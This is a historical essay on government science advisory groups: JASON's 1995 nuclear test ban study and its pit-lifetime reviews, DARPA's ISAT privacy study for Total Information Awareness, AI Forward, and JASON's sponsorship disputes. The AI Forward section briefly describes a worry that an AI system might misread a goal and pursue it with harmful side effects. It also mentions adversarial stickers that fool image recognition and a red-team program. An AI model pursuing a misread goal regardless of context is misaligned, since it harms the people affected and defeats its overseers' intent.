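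Negotiators in Geneva still had to agree on what to ban. American diplomats wanted to exempt "hydronuclear" experiments, in which the nuclear reaction releases no more energy than four pounds of TNT. According to press reports that a senator cited in August 1995, Britain wanted a limit of 100 pounds, Russia 10 tons and France 100 to 200 tons. The Pentagon wanted the right to test at up to 500 tons for about ten years, until the stewardship facilities were ready, in case someone found a grave flaw in an important weapon.

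The figure of 500 tons is about the yield at which a process called boosting begins in a warhead's first stage, the primary. Ordinary explosives squeeze the primary's hollow plutonium core, called the pit, until a chain reaction starts. The heat ignites a little deuterium and tritium gas inside the pit, and the neutrons from this fusion boost the primary by speeding up the chain reaction. The primary then sets off a much larger second stage. If it fails to boost properly, it may be too weak to do so.

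Senator Jon Kyl of Arizona gave the laboratories' main argument in a debate printed in the Congressional Record (1995). The Lawrence Livermore laboratory estimated that a third of the designs that entered the stockpile between 1958 and 1987 had needed nuclear tests after deployment to resolve problems. In three-quarters of those cases, testing had revealed the problem. Nobody had yet proved that stewardship could do the same job, and Senator Dirk Kempthorne of Idaho said it might take ten years to set up and another ten to check. Others feared that experienced test staff would lose their skills.

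### The panel and its evidence

The Energy Department commissioned the study through MITRE, JASON's manager, and gave the panel access to classified data. Sidney Drell chaired the panel. According to Garwin (1995), in *The Maintenance of Nuclear Weapon Stockpiles Without Nuclear Explosion Testing*, Drell brought in four longtime laboratory employees as full-time members and authors. Seymour Sack of Livermore and John Richter of Los Alamos had designed primaries, and John Kammerdiener of Los Alamos had designed second stages. Robert Peurifoy, a retired vice president of Sandia, had overseen the parts of the weapons outside the nuclear explosive. Richard Garwin, also one of the 14 authors, had helped design the device for the 1952 Mike test, a 10-megaton hydrogen explosion. Several authors had therefore built the kind of weapons they were assessing, whereas JASON's physicists had been new to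 climate science in 1979.

The panel reviewed the record of each type of warhead that the United States planned to keep. The government had conducted more than 1,000 nuclear tests, about 150 of them on modern weapons in the previous 20 years. The full report was secret, but the panel wrote an unclassified four-page summary.

### What each size of test would teach

In *Nuclear Testing* (1995), Drell, Cornwall and colleagues reported high confidence in the existing weapons and then asked what tests of various sizes would add.

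A test with a yield below four pounds required such drastic changes to the primary that it would reveal little about the real weapon. At best it could confirm that a warhead would not produce a nuclear explosion if its chemical explosive went off by accident at one point. The panel saw no need to confirm this again, because the laboratories could check new accident scenarios with computer models and data from old tests. In tests of up to 100 tons, scientists could study the chain reaction before boosting, but the panel called this "a partial and possibly misleading performance indicator."

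The panel took the case for 500-ton tests more seriously, because scientists could watch the gas ignite and estimate whether the primary would reach full power. But the weapons in doubt would be those the laboratories rebuilt years later, perhaps with new manufacturing methods, and a few years of tests in the 1990s could not check them. Testing would have to continue indefinitely, and the treaty would then limit the size of explosions instead of banning them.

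Garwin also thought ignition might be less sensitive to defects than the full explosion, in which case the small tests would miss real problems. If ignition was more sensitive, good weapons would appear to fail, and the laboratories would probably redesign them and then need much larger tests.

If a flaw were so serious that only a nuclear test could certify the repair, the test would need a yield above 10 kilotons to be useful, more than 20 times the limit the Pentagon wanted. The United States would have to leave the treaty to conduct such a test. Drell and colleagues noted that treaties normally let a country withdraw to protect its "supreme national interest," and advised the government to declare that it would do so if necessary.

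The JASON panel also answered Livermore's figures by reviewing the past problems that had needed nuclear tests. It found that most came from incomplete or inadequate design work, which the laboratories had since corrected. This finding was the most important step in the argument, but outsiders could not check it because the details were in the secret text.

The panel preferred inspecting weapons closely, rebuilding aging parts and widening the primary's margin, meaning the gap between the power it produces and the power it needs. Adding more boost gas, or replacing it more often, would help widen that margin. The panel warned against other "improvements" that might make a proven design unreliable. It conceded that many small changes might eventually weaken confidence in the weapons, and assumed that the country would design no new ones.

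### A leaked draft and a presidential decision

The panel agreed on its conclusions by July 16, the fiftieth anniversary of the first nuclear explosion. Over the next few weeks Drell briefed senior officials, military leaders and the heads of the three laboratories, and left them copies of the summary.

On August 4 the Senate debated whether to spend $50 million on preparations for hydronuclear tests. Senator Jeff Bingaman of New Mexico, who opposed the spending, quoted a 1994 JASON report against such tests. Harry Reid of Nevada, where the government had its test site, responded by reading from a newer draft, which supported experiments with explosives and nuclear material "that do not reach criticality," meaning they never start a self-sustaining chain reaction. Reid took this as support for hydronuclear tests, but those do reach criticality briefly. The same section of the report also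 found no persuasive case for using them to detect small changes in performance.

O'Leary, upset at this use of the report, telephoned Senator James Exon of Nebraska, who was leading the opposition to the funding, and sent him the full summary for the record. Her department cleared it for release the same day, whereas JASON's 1967 nuclear study had taken 35 years to reach the public. The Senate still kept the funding, as Reid noted in the Congressional Record for September 5.

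Clinton made his decision on the evening of August 10, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Clinton to Seek Lasting End to All Nuclear Tests* (1995). He rejected both the four-pound exemption and the Pentagon's 500 tons. The article noted that the week before, a panel of scientists and weapons designers had advised the administration that neither was essential.

President Clinton (1995) credited the energy secretary and the laboratory directors, writing in *Statement on Comprehensive Nuclear Weapons Test Ban Negotiations* that they had assured him that stewardship could maintain the weapons without nuclear testing. He did not name JASON there or in his spoken remarks, published in the White House's *Statement by the President* (1995). Later that year he again said that the directors' assurances had enabled him to decide.

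### Other reasons for choosing zero

Clinton had wanted a test ban since 1993, and in May 1995 the nuclear powers promised to finish one by 1996 as part of the bargain that made the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent. His adviser Robert Bell explained his decision to reporters in the White House's *Press Briefing by Special Assistant to the President for Defense Policy* (1995). The administration thought it had very little chance of persuading other countries to accept a 500-ton limit. It had also waited to see who would become president of France. On August 10, hours before Clinton decided, French diplomats in Geneva appeared to accept a complete ban, although France still planned a last series of tests in the Pacific.

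Bell denied that Clinton had overruled the Pentagon and called the recommendation unanimous. Clinton addressed the Pentagon's worry by promising to consider withdrawing from the treaty if officials could no longer certify a critical weapon. JASON had recommended nearly the same promise a week earlier. The similarity suggests that officials used the report, but the withdrawal clause was standard, and they could have thought of it themselves.

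JASON probably had most of its influence through the laboratory directors. In May, Sig Hecker of Los Alamos told senators that his laboratory planned to collect hydronuclear data on every weapon in the stockpile. By August the directors were assuring Clinton that they could manage without nuclear testing. Between those dates, Drell had briefed them on the study, which would have been hard to dismiss because some of their own best-known designers had signed it. Clinton's commitment to fund stewardship over the next decade and beyond explains the change equally well. The study may therefore have changed the treaty's terms or merely made it easier for the directors to accept terms that Clinton already preferred.

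Reid called the report political and its conclusions "preordained," and said that some members of the panel favored hydronuclear experiments. The Heritage Foundation's *Will America Remain a Nuclear Power?*, a conservative critique, found it suspicious that Drell had changed his mind since leading a 1990 study of warhead safety. But the 1990 panel had considered how to make warheads safer, for example with explosives less likely to detonate in a fire, while the 1995 panel asked whether the existing warheads would keep working. Drell had also supported more tests in 1993, so he had not always opposed testing.

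Greg Mello, a critic of the laboratories, had the opposite complaint. In *Ask Few Questions, Get Few Answers* (1995), a review of JASON's 1994 stewardship study, he wrote that Drell and many of his colleagues were too close to the Energy Department to be independent. The department had not asked them which of its expensive projects were essential. Mello's criticism also applies in part to the 1995 report, which endorsed the program its sponsor was already planning.

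The United States signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996, but the Senate rejected it in 1999. Opponents still questioned whether weapons could be kept reliable without tests, and also whether violations could be detected.

### How long plutonium lasts

Without nuclear tests, the age of the stockpile's plutonium pits became an important question, because radioactive decay slowly damages the metal from within. Nuclear Watch New Mexico, a group that campaigns against new weapons, asked Bingaman for legislation requiring an independent review, and JASON took on the work.

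In November 2006 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the weapons, sent Congress JASON's review of the laboratories' studies of pit lifetimes. The laboratories had estimated that most pits would last at least 85 years, according to a press report quoted on the blog Arms Control Wonk (2006). JASON concluded that most types of primary had minimum lifetimes of more than 100 years. The laboratories had remedies available or planned for the rest.

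Critics immediately used the estimate to argue against the Reliable Replacement Warhead, a proposed family of new designs with wider margins. On the day Congress received the report, Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Independent Review Confirms Plutonium Pits Last A Century* (2006) called the reasons for new designs "seriously undermined." In April 2007, an American Physical Society newsletter also said the report cast doubt on the need for the warhead. JASON's conclusion was narrower, because a durable pit does not prove that the rest of a warhead ages well.

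The government had given up the idea by 2008. According to von Hippel, it did so because most people in the weapons establishment had concluded that they understood the old designs well enough to maintain them. The laboratories had also widened the margins of the old primaries by adding boost gas, as JASON had suggested in 1995.

A Senate committee later asked for a new assessment. In 2019 NNSA, which had kept JASON running that spring after the Pentagon dropped its contract, agreed to split the work in two. JASON wrote a short update that November and its full study followed on March 25, 2026. The study's summary was initially restricted to NNSA and its contractors, but NNSA later released it. In the summary, JASON (2026) defined a pit's lifetime as the point at which aging causes an unacceptable loss of margin in a given weapon.

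The new study found that the plutonium was aging slowly, according to the Arms Control Association's *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’*. This weakened the case for NNSA's plan to make 80 new pits a year at two sites. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *NNSA Releases New Plutonium Life Study* put the average age of existing pits at about 43 years and the cost of one of the two plants at more than $30 billion. But JASON also advised NNSA to develop the ability to make pits in case aging caused problems later, so supporters of the plants can also cite the study.

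By then the country was again arguing about nuclear tests. President Trump had said in October 2025 that he had told the Pentagon to start testing. It is unclear whether either side has since cited JASON. The 2026 study would help opponents of testing, because it removes one reason to fear that old weapons might fail. The 1995 report would be less useful against someone who wanted to test a new warhead, since Drell's panel had assumed that the United States would not design any.

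## DARPA's study groups and workshops

JASON's 1995 study of nuclear testing answered a question from the government, but DARPA more often wants outsiders to suggest what it should work on next. The agency pays universities, companies and other laboratories to do all its research, so it depends on outsiders for ideas. It gets some of these ideas from standing study groups and invitation-only workshops, and for 30 years it supported a program that introduces young professors to defense problems. In 2002, while DARPA was developing a system to search personal records for signs of terrorism, one of the study groups examined how to protect privacy. Congress cut off the system's funding the next year, and the research on privacy safeguards also ended.

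### From an idea to a program

Most DARPA programs depend on a program manager, an official who usually serves for three to five years. The manager finds out what the armed forces need and what scientists think is becoming possible, and then designs a set of projects with a technical goal, a budget and a deadline. The head of the manager's office and then the agency's director must approve the plan.

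To get a project approved, DARPA managers should be able to answer the Heilmeier Catechism, a list of questions named after George Heilmeier, who ran the agency from 1975 to 1977. The first is "What are you trying to do?" Others cover how it is done today, what is new about the approach, who would care, what it would cost and how to check progress. Another is "What are the risks?", which a manager can answer by explaining how the project might fail, without discussing whom it might harm if it worked.

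Outsiders can influence a program when its manager holds a workshop, asks companies for information, consults an advisory group or pays for a "seedling," a small project that tests an idea. In a 2026 solicitation, DARPA gave priority to short studies and experiments that could inform new programs, and told applicants that an ideal study would help a manager answer some of Heilmeier's questions.

*DARPA's Process for Creating New Programs* (Cheney and Van Atta, 2019) traces the origins of nine programs, including the first stealth aircraft. In 1974 Chuck Myers, a Pentagon official, described to DARPA's Robert Moore a combat plane that radar could hardly detect. DARPA asked aircraft companies for designs. Lockheed was not invited, but it volunteered to take part without pay and produced one of the only two credible designs. Heilmeier refused to go ahead without the Air Force, which doubted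 the plane's value. Malcolm Currie, the Pentagon's research chief, won its support by promising that the money would not come from existing Air Force programs, especially the F-16. The idea therefore came from inside the Pentagon and the designs from industry, with no advisory group in between.

The other cases vary, and the two researchers warned against generalizing from them. They usually relied on one interview per program, some of them with people they already knew, and DARPA publicizes its successes more than its failures. Many of their cases also date from unusual periods, such as 2001 to 2008, when director Tony Tether ran the agency from the top down. The researchers list JASON and the Defense Science Board among the possible influences on a program, but nine hand-picked cases can't show how often such groups matter. Matt Turek, deputy director of DARPA's Information Innovation Office,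 said in CSIS's *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024) that ideas at the agency are "very bottom-up-driven," meaning that they come from its program managers.

### ISAT, the computing group

DARPA created the Information Science and Technology (ISAT) study group in 1987 to give its offices an independent view of computing research. The group had 30 members serving three-year terms according to *Michael Littman Named To DARPA ISAT Study Group* (Polhemus, 2015), and 40 members according to Vanderbilt University's *Wisniewski named to DARPA ISAT Study Group to assess future research directions* (2024). Most members named in such announcements are professors, but some work for companies. In August 2025 DARPA appointed the chief technology officer of a data security firm, according to Virtru's *Wayne Chung Appointed to DARPA ISAT Study Group* (2025).

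ISAT runs about three large studies a year. Members nominate topics in the summer, and the group chooses a few by early winter. The studies take place in the spring and early summer and end at a week-long retreat. Each member is expected to lead or help lead at least one study during a term and to work on one every year.

In Zimmerman's *Professor John Byers Joins DARPA's ISAT Study Group*, Byers, a Boston University computer scientist who joined the group in 2020, described how studies begin. Members pitch ideas, and small groups form around the pitches and improve them over several days until the best ones win. The groups then decide which outside experts to invite. A completed study ends with an "out-brief," a presentation to DARPA's leaders. Byers said that ideas that could change the world come only after "lots and lots of dead ends."

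ISAT's members thus have more freedom than JASON's to choose their questions but less independence from their sponsor. They also tend to come from the same institutions. The University of Washington's Allen School of computer science once counted 11 current members who had taught or studied there, which would be more than a quarter of the group even at its largest. Ed Lazowska, a professor at the school and a former ISAT chair, called the school "wonderfully over-represented." But Byers knew only about a tenth of the group when he joined.

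### The Defense Sciences Research Council

The Defense Sciences Research Council advised DARPA on sciences other than computing, which ISAT covers, and helped shape two programs on materials. Engineers making complex new alloys and ceramics used to heat, cool and press them according to a recipe and test the result afterward, and a small variation could ruin a batch. DARPA held a series of brainstorming sessions where the council's advisers, its own program managers and people from manufacturing came up with Intelligent Processing of Materials. In this approach, sensors monitor the material as it forms, and engineers compare the readings with a model of the expected process. If the two differ, the engineers adjust the process in time to save the batch.

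The second program, Accelerated Insertion of Materials, tried to shorten the decade or two it took designers to trust a new material. Companies could design a new jet engine in a few years. The program manager, Leo Christodoulou, asked what a designer would need to know before using a new material, and the researchers then combined computer models with laboratory tests to supply that information sooner.

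Two materials scientists praised these programs in Defense Media Network's *The Stuff of National Security* (2018). One of them, Greg Olson, had founded a company based on the computational methods that the second program promoted. His praise is better evidence for the program's importance than for the council's, because DARPA had consulted the whole materials research community, of which the council was only one part.

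### Total Information Awareness

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, John Poindexter approached Pentagon officials with a plan to find terrorists by searching computer records. Poindexter was a retired admiral who had been President Reagan's national security adviser. A jury had convicted him of five felonies over the Iran-Contra affair, but an appeals court overturned the verdict. He had also issued a directive extending military authority over civilian computer security, part of the policy that Congress reversed in 1987. The Pentagon hired him, and in January 2002 DARPA set up the Information Awareness Office under his direction. Its main project was Total Information Awareness.

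Poindexter argued that terrorists must buy things, travel and communicate, and that these transactions form a recognizable pattern. Doug Dyer, a DARPA official, cited Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The cult had already tried to buy chemical weapons, stockpiled chemicals, tested its gas on sheep in Australia and used it in an attempt to kill three judges. Different organizations held fragments of this information, and nobody put them together. DARPA wanted software that could combine such fragments from financial, medical, travel, housing and veterinary records.

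The danger was that the software would have to search the records of millions of innocent people to find a few guilty ones. DARPA's budget documents put the cost of the project and its component programs at $240 million for 2001 to 2003, according to *Total "Terrorism" Information Awareness (TIA)* by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a Washington advocacy group.

### What "Security with Privacy" proposed

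"Security with Privacy," ISAT's 2002 study, recommended that the Pentagon do more research on privacy technology. J. D. Tygar, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, chaired the study, and the other members chose to remain anonymous. The study stated that it was "not a review of Total Information Awareness." It did not address policy or say whether the government should build such a system.

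In December 2002, *Privacy in Sensor Webs and Distributed Information Systems* (Tygar, 2002) set out a research plan that Tygar adapted partly from his commentary on the study. Its main idea was "selective revelation," or giving an analyst information in stages. For example, an analyst might ask whether anyone has recently bought unusual quantities of certain chemicals and also rented a large truck. Software searches the private records behind a security barrier and answers only yes or no. If the answer is yes, the analyst asks a judge or another authority for permission to learn the person's name.

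Innocent people would stay anonymous to the analyst, but the software would still have searched their records. Selective revelation therefore moves the legal check from before the search to after it. People who objected mainly to officials reading their files might accept this change. EPIC objected to giving the government access to private data without suspicion or a warrant, which selective revelation would still allow.

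The barrier was also hard to build because the records belonged to many companies and agencies. Each collection needed its own barrier, and the barriers had to work together. The National Research Council later noted in *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) that releasing only harmless data from each of several databases does not guarantee privacy once the data are merged.

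Tygar also wanted "strong audit," a tamper-resistant log of every query, so that somebody could "watch the watchers." He thought such a log would probably have exposed, very early, spies like Aldrich Ames, the CIA officer who worked for Moscow. But foreign intelligence services would badly want to read it, and finding improper queries among millions of proper ones would be another data-mining problem.

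The third technique was software that reads labels on the data and applies the right privacy rules. American law treats video rentals differently from airline tickets, and Tygar thought officials confused by such differences sometimes broke the rules and sometimes failed to use information they were entitled to see. He admitted that labeling had been a "spectacular failure" in the Orange Book, the Pentagon's computer security standard of the 1980s, but he expected it to work better if the labels advised people instead of controlling the machine.

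He acknowledged that none of these techniques solved the problem that people change their behavior when they know someone is watching. After September 2001, for example, airport staff tended to search the first passengers to board, so experienced travelers tried to be tenth in line. If surveillance had the same effect, analysts might respond by digging further into private records, leaving everyone with less privacy.

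### What DARPA funded

DARPA did pay for research of this kind. Its *Report to Congress regarding the Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003) described a program called Genisys Privacy Protection, with planned spending of about $13.8 million over three years. Genisys, the database program it was meant to make safer, was to receive $22.8 million over the same period. The researchers were to develop privacy algorithms first, then a "trusted guard" for personal data, and finally automatic auditing by 2006.

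The Palo Alto Research Center in California won a 42-month contract worth $3.5 million, according to InternetNews' *DARPA Funds TIA Privacy Study*. Its researchers designed a "privacy appliance" that would sit between the analyst and a company's records, block queries that might identify an ordinary citizen, give names only to authorized users and keep a log that nobody could alter. According to eWeek's *Privacy Appliance Is OK*, an analyst would need the equivalent of a search warrant to see personal details. An independent organization would run a second appliance for queries that crossed several databases.

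These plans closely match Tygar's. The timing also fits, since the Genisys work began in the fiscal year that started in October 2002. When Poindexter resigned in August 2003, he cited the ISAT study as an example of his office's efforts to protect innocent people. This is good evidence that his office used the study, at least in its own defense, but weaker evidence that the study caused the spending. Tygar wrote that privacy had been a central goal of Total Information Awareness from the beginning, and his contacts in the office might have funded the same research without ISAT.

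### How the public learned of the study

*The New York Times* reported on Total Information Awareness on November 9, 2002. On November 21, EPIC filed a Freedom of Information Act request for DARPA's records on the program's legal basis and its effects on privacy. The Pentagon refused to treat EPIC as a news organization, a status that would have sped up the request, and EPIC asked a federal judge to intervene (Government Executive, *Privacy group sues Pentagon for documents on 'total information' project*, 2002).

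On December 19, EPIC reported that the Pentagon had produced one document, "Security with Privacy." EPIC had asked about the privacy implications of a surveillance program, but the study's members had said they were not reviewing that program. The lawsuit later produced 180 pages on the contractors that had sought money from Poindexter's office. Internal messages that EPIC published in 2004 showed that DARPA staff had considered the data broker Acxiom as a source of personal information, and that an Acxiom executive had suggested ways to avoid public scrutiny.

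Tygar acknowledged the study publicly at a conference in Tokyo on December 10 and 11, a week before EPIC announced its release, and it later appeared on his university web page. But few people outside his field would have known to look for it.

### What Congress ended

In February 2003 Congress gave the Pentagon 90 days to report on the program's effects on privacy and restricted its use on Americans. In its report, delivered on May 20, DARPA promised audit trails, anonymous data and selective revelation. It also renamed the program Terrorism Information Awareness, saying the old name had led some people to think the government was compiling dossiers on citizens. The Senate still voted unanimously in July to block the money. In September Congress eliminated the program's funding and closed Poindexter's office.

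The Pentagon's inspector general reached a similar judgment in December. DARPA had no duty to assess the effects on privacy, but he thought it would have been "prudent" to do so, according to Government Executive's *Pentagon failed to study privacy issues in data-mining effort, IG says* (2004). The ISAT study had not done this, because its members worked on technical safeguards and did not examine the dangers of this particular system.

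Another group of outsiders, the Technology and Privacy Advisory Committee, did take up the policy question. The Pentagon set it up as an official advisory committee during the controversy. In May 2004, after Congress had already acted, the committee recommended that agencies get permission from a special federal court before mining data that could identify Americans. It could say so publicly because its job was to advise on law and policy, while ISAT's was to find research topics.

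The ban also had an exception that allowed spending on foreign intelligence tools, described in a classified annex, as long as agencies used them only abroad or against foreigners. According to the National Research Council, much of the research moved to a group that builds technology mainly for the NSA, often with new names and the same contracts. The privacy appliance did not move with that research, and work on it stopped.

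K. A. Taipale, a scholar of law and technology, called the ban a probable "pyrrhic victory" for civil liberties because a public program would have been more likely than a secret one to produce rules and safeguards. His argument is persuasive, but it assumes the safeguards would have worked and officials would have used them. The council found little detail on how the privacy appliance would hide identities in practice, and none of the methods would have limited what authorized users did with the records they received.

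### AI Forward

DARPA used a more open method in 2023, when it began AI Forward, a project on trustworthy artificial intelligence. For an earlier look at AI, in 2016, it had briefed JASON. For AI Forward, it planned to have researchers from industry and universities meet directly with its staff, at an online workshop in June and a meeting in Boston starting in late July. DARPA selected the participants and planned to invite them afterward to write short papers proposing topics it might fund.

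DARPA conceived AI Forward before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, according to DefenseScoop's *How DARPA's AI Forward program seeks 'new directions'*. The agency chose three subjects: the theory of how AI systems work, the engineering of reliable ones, and cooperation between people and machines. Turek compared the state of the art to building a bridge by driving trucks over it until it stopped falling down. Bridge engineers can calculate the load on each beam, but nobody could yet use a description of a large AI model's parts to predict how it would behave.

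He also raised a concern familiar from AI safety, that a machine might misunderstand a goal and pursue it in ways that have harmful side effects because it does not grasp the context. As a remedy, he proposed a "third wave" of AI that would combine explicit rules with statistical learning. He also worried that adversaries might deploy such systems before the United States did and that cheap, automated disinformation would spread.

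In his March 2024 interview with CSIS, a Washington think tank, Turek said about 70 percent of DARPA's programs involved AI or autonomy in some way. His office wanted AI "that we can bet our lives on," but he said he had never been less certain about the right technical approach. His main example of work toward such AI was Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception, a program DARPA had started before the workshops. Its researchers developed defenses against attacks such as a sticker that makes an image-recognition system take a tank for a school bus. They published some of their tools and gave them to the Pentagon's chief AI office.

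Two newer programs address topics similar to AI Forward's. AI Quantified, which DARPA launched in 2024, looks for mathematical guarantees of what an AI system can do, close to what Turek had asked for in his bridge analogy. SABER, launched in 2025, is meant to produce a team that attacks AI-equipped battlefield systems to find their weaknesses. The resemblance doesn't prove that the workshops led to either program. Turek had described the theoretical gap before the first workshop, so participants may have helped DARPA refine a plan it already had.

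### The Defense Science Study Group

The Defense Science Study Group mainly tries to influence people who may later advise the Pentagon, whereas most groups advise it on a subject. In the proceedings of the group's 30th-anniversary symposium, the Institute for Defense Analyses, the nonprofit that runs the program, traced it to a conversation with Larry Lynn, then DARPA's deputy director, about the difficulty of interesting young academic scientists in defense. The program started in 1986, and DARPA supported it for its first 30 years. By 2026 its sponsor was the assistant secretary of defense for science and technology.

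Members spend two years visiting military bases, intelligence agencies and laboratories, and meeting senior Pentagon officials, members of Congress and White House staff. They also write studies on national security topics they choose themselves. According to Syracuse University's *Electrical Engineering and Computer Science Professor Paulo Shakarian Selected*, the organizers choose from more than 150 nominees, judging their academic work, the breadth of their interests and where they live. Shakarian, an AI researcher, had already been an Army major and served two combat tours in Iraq.

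The career of the materials scientist Angela Belcher is an example of how the program might have an effect. Her National Academies biography says she is an alumna of the program, has collaborated with the Defense Department for 25 years, and is a member of the national commission on the security implications of biotechnology. If a laboratory visit in her thirties led to any of this, the influence took decades and no report documents it.

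Such careers are weak evidence that the program works, because it recruits people who are already likely to succeed. The pool of more than 150 nominees suggests strong competition, but it doesn't show how much the two years changed those who got in. The best test would be to compare members with equally qualified nominees whom the organizers rejected, and count how many in each group later advised the government or took office.

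## How JASON lost its sponsors in 2002 and 2019

In late 2001, DARPA tried to choose three members for JASON, as it helps choose the members of its own study groups. JASON refused, and DARPA canceled the contract through which it had funded much of the group's work for 42 years. The Pentagon office that replaced DARPA as sponsor dropped JASON in 2019. Both times, another part of the government that wanted JASON's studies kept the group going.

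### DARPA's three candidates

DARPA's three candidates were two Silicon Valley executives, one from an Internet company and one from a computer firm, and an engineer from the Washington area. JASON's members would not name them and said only that they fell short of the group's standards. Puzzanghera (2002) reported in *Pentagon alienating elite science advisers* that those standards included a record of significant research, a tenured professorship at a research university and a commitment to the long summer session. Requiring tenure excludes almost any company executive, so the two sides disagreed about what kind of person belonged in JASON as well as who should decide.

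DARPA demanded that JASON admit new members DARPA had chosen, and withdrew its $1.5 million a year when JASON turned the candidates down. Roy Schwitters, a University of Texas physicist and JASON member, described the demand as take it or leave it, according to Physics Today's *JASON Courts New Sponsor after DARPA Cancels Contract* (2002).

DARPA's director, Tony Tether, declined to comment on the dispute. The agency's spokeswoman, Jan Walker, said that defense research had moved toward information technology since the Cold War while JASON had kept its "physics orientation." Members replied that nearly 40 percent of them had doctorates in other fields and that they had written ten reports on biology between 1997 and 2001. Their work on biology did not address the complaint about computing, but it is unclear why DARPA needed JASON for computing when it already had its own group in that field,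 ISAT.

Others suspected politics because JASON's findings conflicted with the Bush administration's positions on missile defense and on whether the country might need to resume nuclear testing. Steven Block, a Stanford biophysicist in JASON, blamed "political influence," and congressional staff told Physics Today that many people saw the move that way. Nobody produced a document connecting those findings to the cancellation, and DARPA ran neither the missile defense program nor the nuclear weapons laboratories. President Bush's science adviser, John Marburger, also praised JASON publicly during the dispute.

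DARPA's demand for seats is better evidence of what the agency wanted, although accounts of it come mainly from JASON's side. Several members saw it as an attempt to gain some control over the group's agenda. Three new members could not have outvoted 40 or 50 colleagues, but accepting them would have made it hard to refuse the next director's choices.

Representative Rush Holt of New Jersey defended JASON's independence in a letter of March 26, 2002, arguing that a group would lose its objectivity if the Pentagon picked its members. He also warned that JASON needed a decision by April 1 to hold its spring meeting, where members set the summer agenda. AIP's *Rep. Holt Expresses Concern Over DOD Decision to Disband JASON* (2002) reprinted the letter.

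### A sponsor one level up

The new sponsor was the office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, which oversees DARPA. On May 10 it signed a $3.3 million contract that ran to the end of the year, and MITRE continued to manage the group. JASON kept the right to choose its members and had about 15 studies waiting, according to Physics Today's *JASON Back in Business with New Defense Contract* (2002).

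JASON had defied its main sponsor and survived, but the episode exposed a weakness in its finances. More than half of its budget came from other agencies, such as the Energy Department, and that money had to pass through a Pentagon contract. During the three months without a contract, work for those agencies stalled too, including some on counterterrorism. Under the new arrangement, the money still passed through a Pentagon contract, but a different office controlled it.

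### The letter of March 28, 2019

The Pentagon's umbrella agreement for JASON studies ran for five years at a time. An official told Aftergood that the department began arranging a nearly identical replacement in November 2018, invited bids, and planned to announce the winner in mid-March. Instead, on March 28, three days before the old contract ended, the department wrote to MITRE to cancel the solicitation.

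Jeffrey Mervis and Ann Finkbeiner broke the story in *Science* on April 9, 2019. Defense One's *The Pentagon Is Killing a Key Independent-Research Program* (2019) quoted the letter that *Science* had obtained. According to the letter, the Pentagon's research and engineering office had expected to need several studies but now needed only one, so a new open-ended contract did "not make economic sense at this time."

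At a hearing on the day the story appeared, Representative Jim Cooper of Tennessee, who chaired the House subcommittee on nuclear forces, asked NNSA head Lisa Gordon-Hagerty whether she knew that the Pentagon had ended the contract. She said she had heard that "something was going on" and had asked her staff to find out more. Her agency was itself trying to commission JASON studies.

Heather Babb, a Pentagon spokeswoman, said the department had not terminated anything, which was technically true because the contract had expired. The final order paying MITRE to run the program ran until April 30. Babb told Defense News that the department might still buy a single study, perhaps on electronic warfare. But JASON was set up to produce 10 to 15 studies a year, and a person familiar with the program told Defense One that it could not operate on just one. JASON's vice chair, Ellen Williams, expected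 the group to effectively break up after its spring meeting, according to Gizmodo's *Pentagon's Independent Science Research Group, the Jasons, Is Set to Disband* (2019).

MITRE announced that it was ending its support for JASON, as the letter had instructed. JASON chooses its own members, but MITRE holds the contract, which limits JASON's independence in a less obvious way. MITRE was receiving about $1.8 billion a year in federal awards around that time, according to Federal Compass' *Contract Award to MITRE Corporation for Program Management and Logistic Support*, so it had little reason to fight the Pentagon over a program worth a few million dollars a year.

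### The nuclear agency's contract

On April 25, five days before the money ran out, NNSA offered to take over as sponsor. Its terms closely matched those of the lost contract, except that the new one would last only eight months from June 1, according to Physics World's *Last-minute intervention saves JASON government advisory panel from closure* (2019). The offer also preserved JASON's work for other agencies, including a study of research security that NSF had approached JASON about in March.

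Members of both parties and both houses of Congress wrote to the acting defense secretary on May 3. They thanked NNSA but wanted a permanent home for JASON, and suggested the Pentagon's research office, its acquisition office or NNSA itself. The Federation of American Scientists, which published a summary of the letter, thought it would be pointless to force JASON on a research office that did not want it.

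NNSA awarded the contract to MITRE on June 6, initially for $5 million. The agency later extended it by up to a year while the Pentagon worked to restore the old arrangement, according to Defense Daily's *NNSA Extends JASONs Contract for One Year*. Spending had reached $12 million by the time the contract ended in March 2021.

This arrangement had its own conflict of interest, because for nearly two years JASON depended on NNSA, and JASON's studies might undercut the agency's plans for new plutonium pits. JASON's 2026 study did undercut them, which is some evidence that the arrangement had not compromised JASON's independence, but by then NNSA no longer controlled JASON's main contract.

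### Punishment or poor value

Aftergood thought the Pentagon had perhaps stopped paying for JASON because of its bluntness. The group offered "the opposite of cheerleading," he said in the NPR story that WAMC carried. He also saw a trend, because the Navy had recently closed its own long-standing research advisory committee. But Physics World called his explanation speculation, and the official who explained the contract to him did not know why the department had canceled the solicitation. The research office would not answer Aftergood's questions.

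The evidence about who made the decision is better. Thomas (2019) reported in *Congress Passes National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2020* that Michael Griffin, the under secretary in charge of research and engineering, had sought to end the contract. In April, Gizmodo (2019), citing *Science*, had named him only as the probable source of the decision. Neither account establishes his reasons. Griffin also proposed that year to move the Strategic Capabilities Office, which finds new uses for existing weapons, into DARPA, so he may have wanted fewer organizations to oversee.

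Critics never identified a study that had angered him, and they might not have been able to, since sponsors keep many of the reports from the public. That spring DARPA rejected an appeal for the release of "Counterspace," an unclassified JASON study from 2016.

The Pentagon's financial argument was stronger than most critics allowed. The studies program had cost about $35 million over five years, according to Inside Defense, and much of JASON's cost goes to keeping it available. The contract that followed in 2021 gives an idea of the proportions. Federal Compass' *Program Management and Logistic Support to the JASON Program* lists one order of $30.7 million, apparently for running the program, and 19 others through July 2022 of about $30,000 to $680,000 each. An office that wanted one study could reasonably object to paying for meetings, staff and secure rooms that mostly served other agencies.

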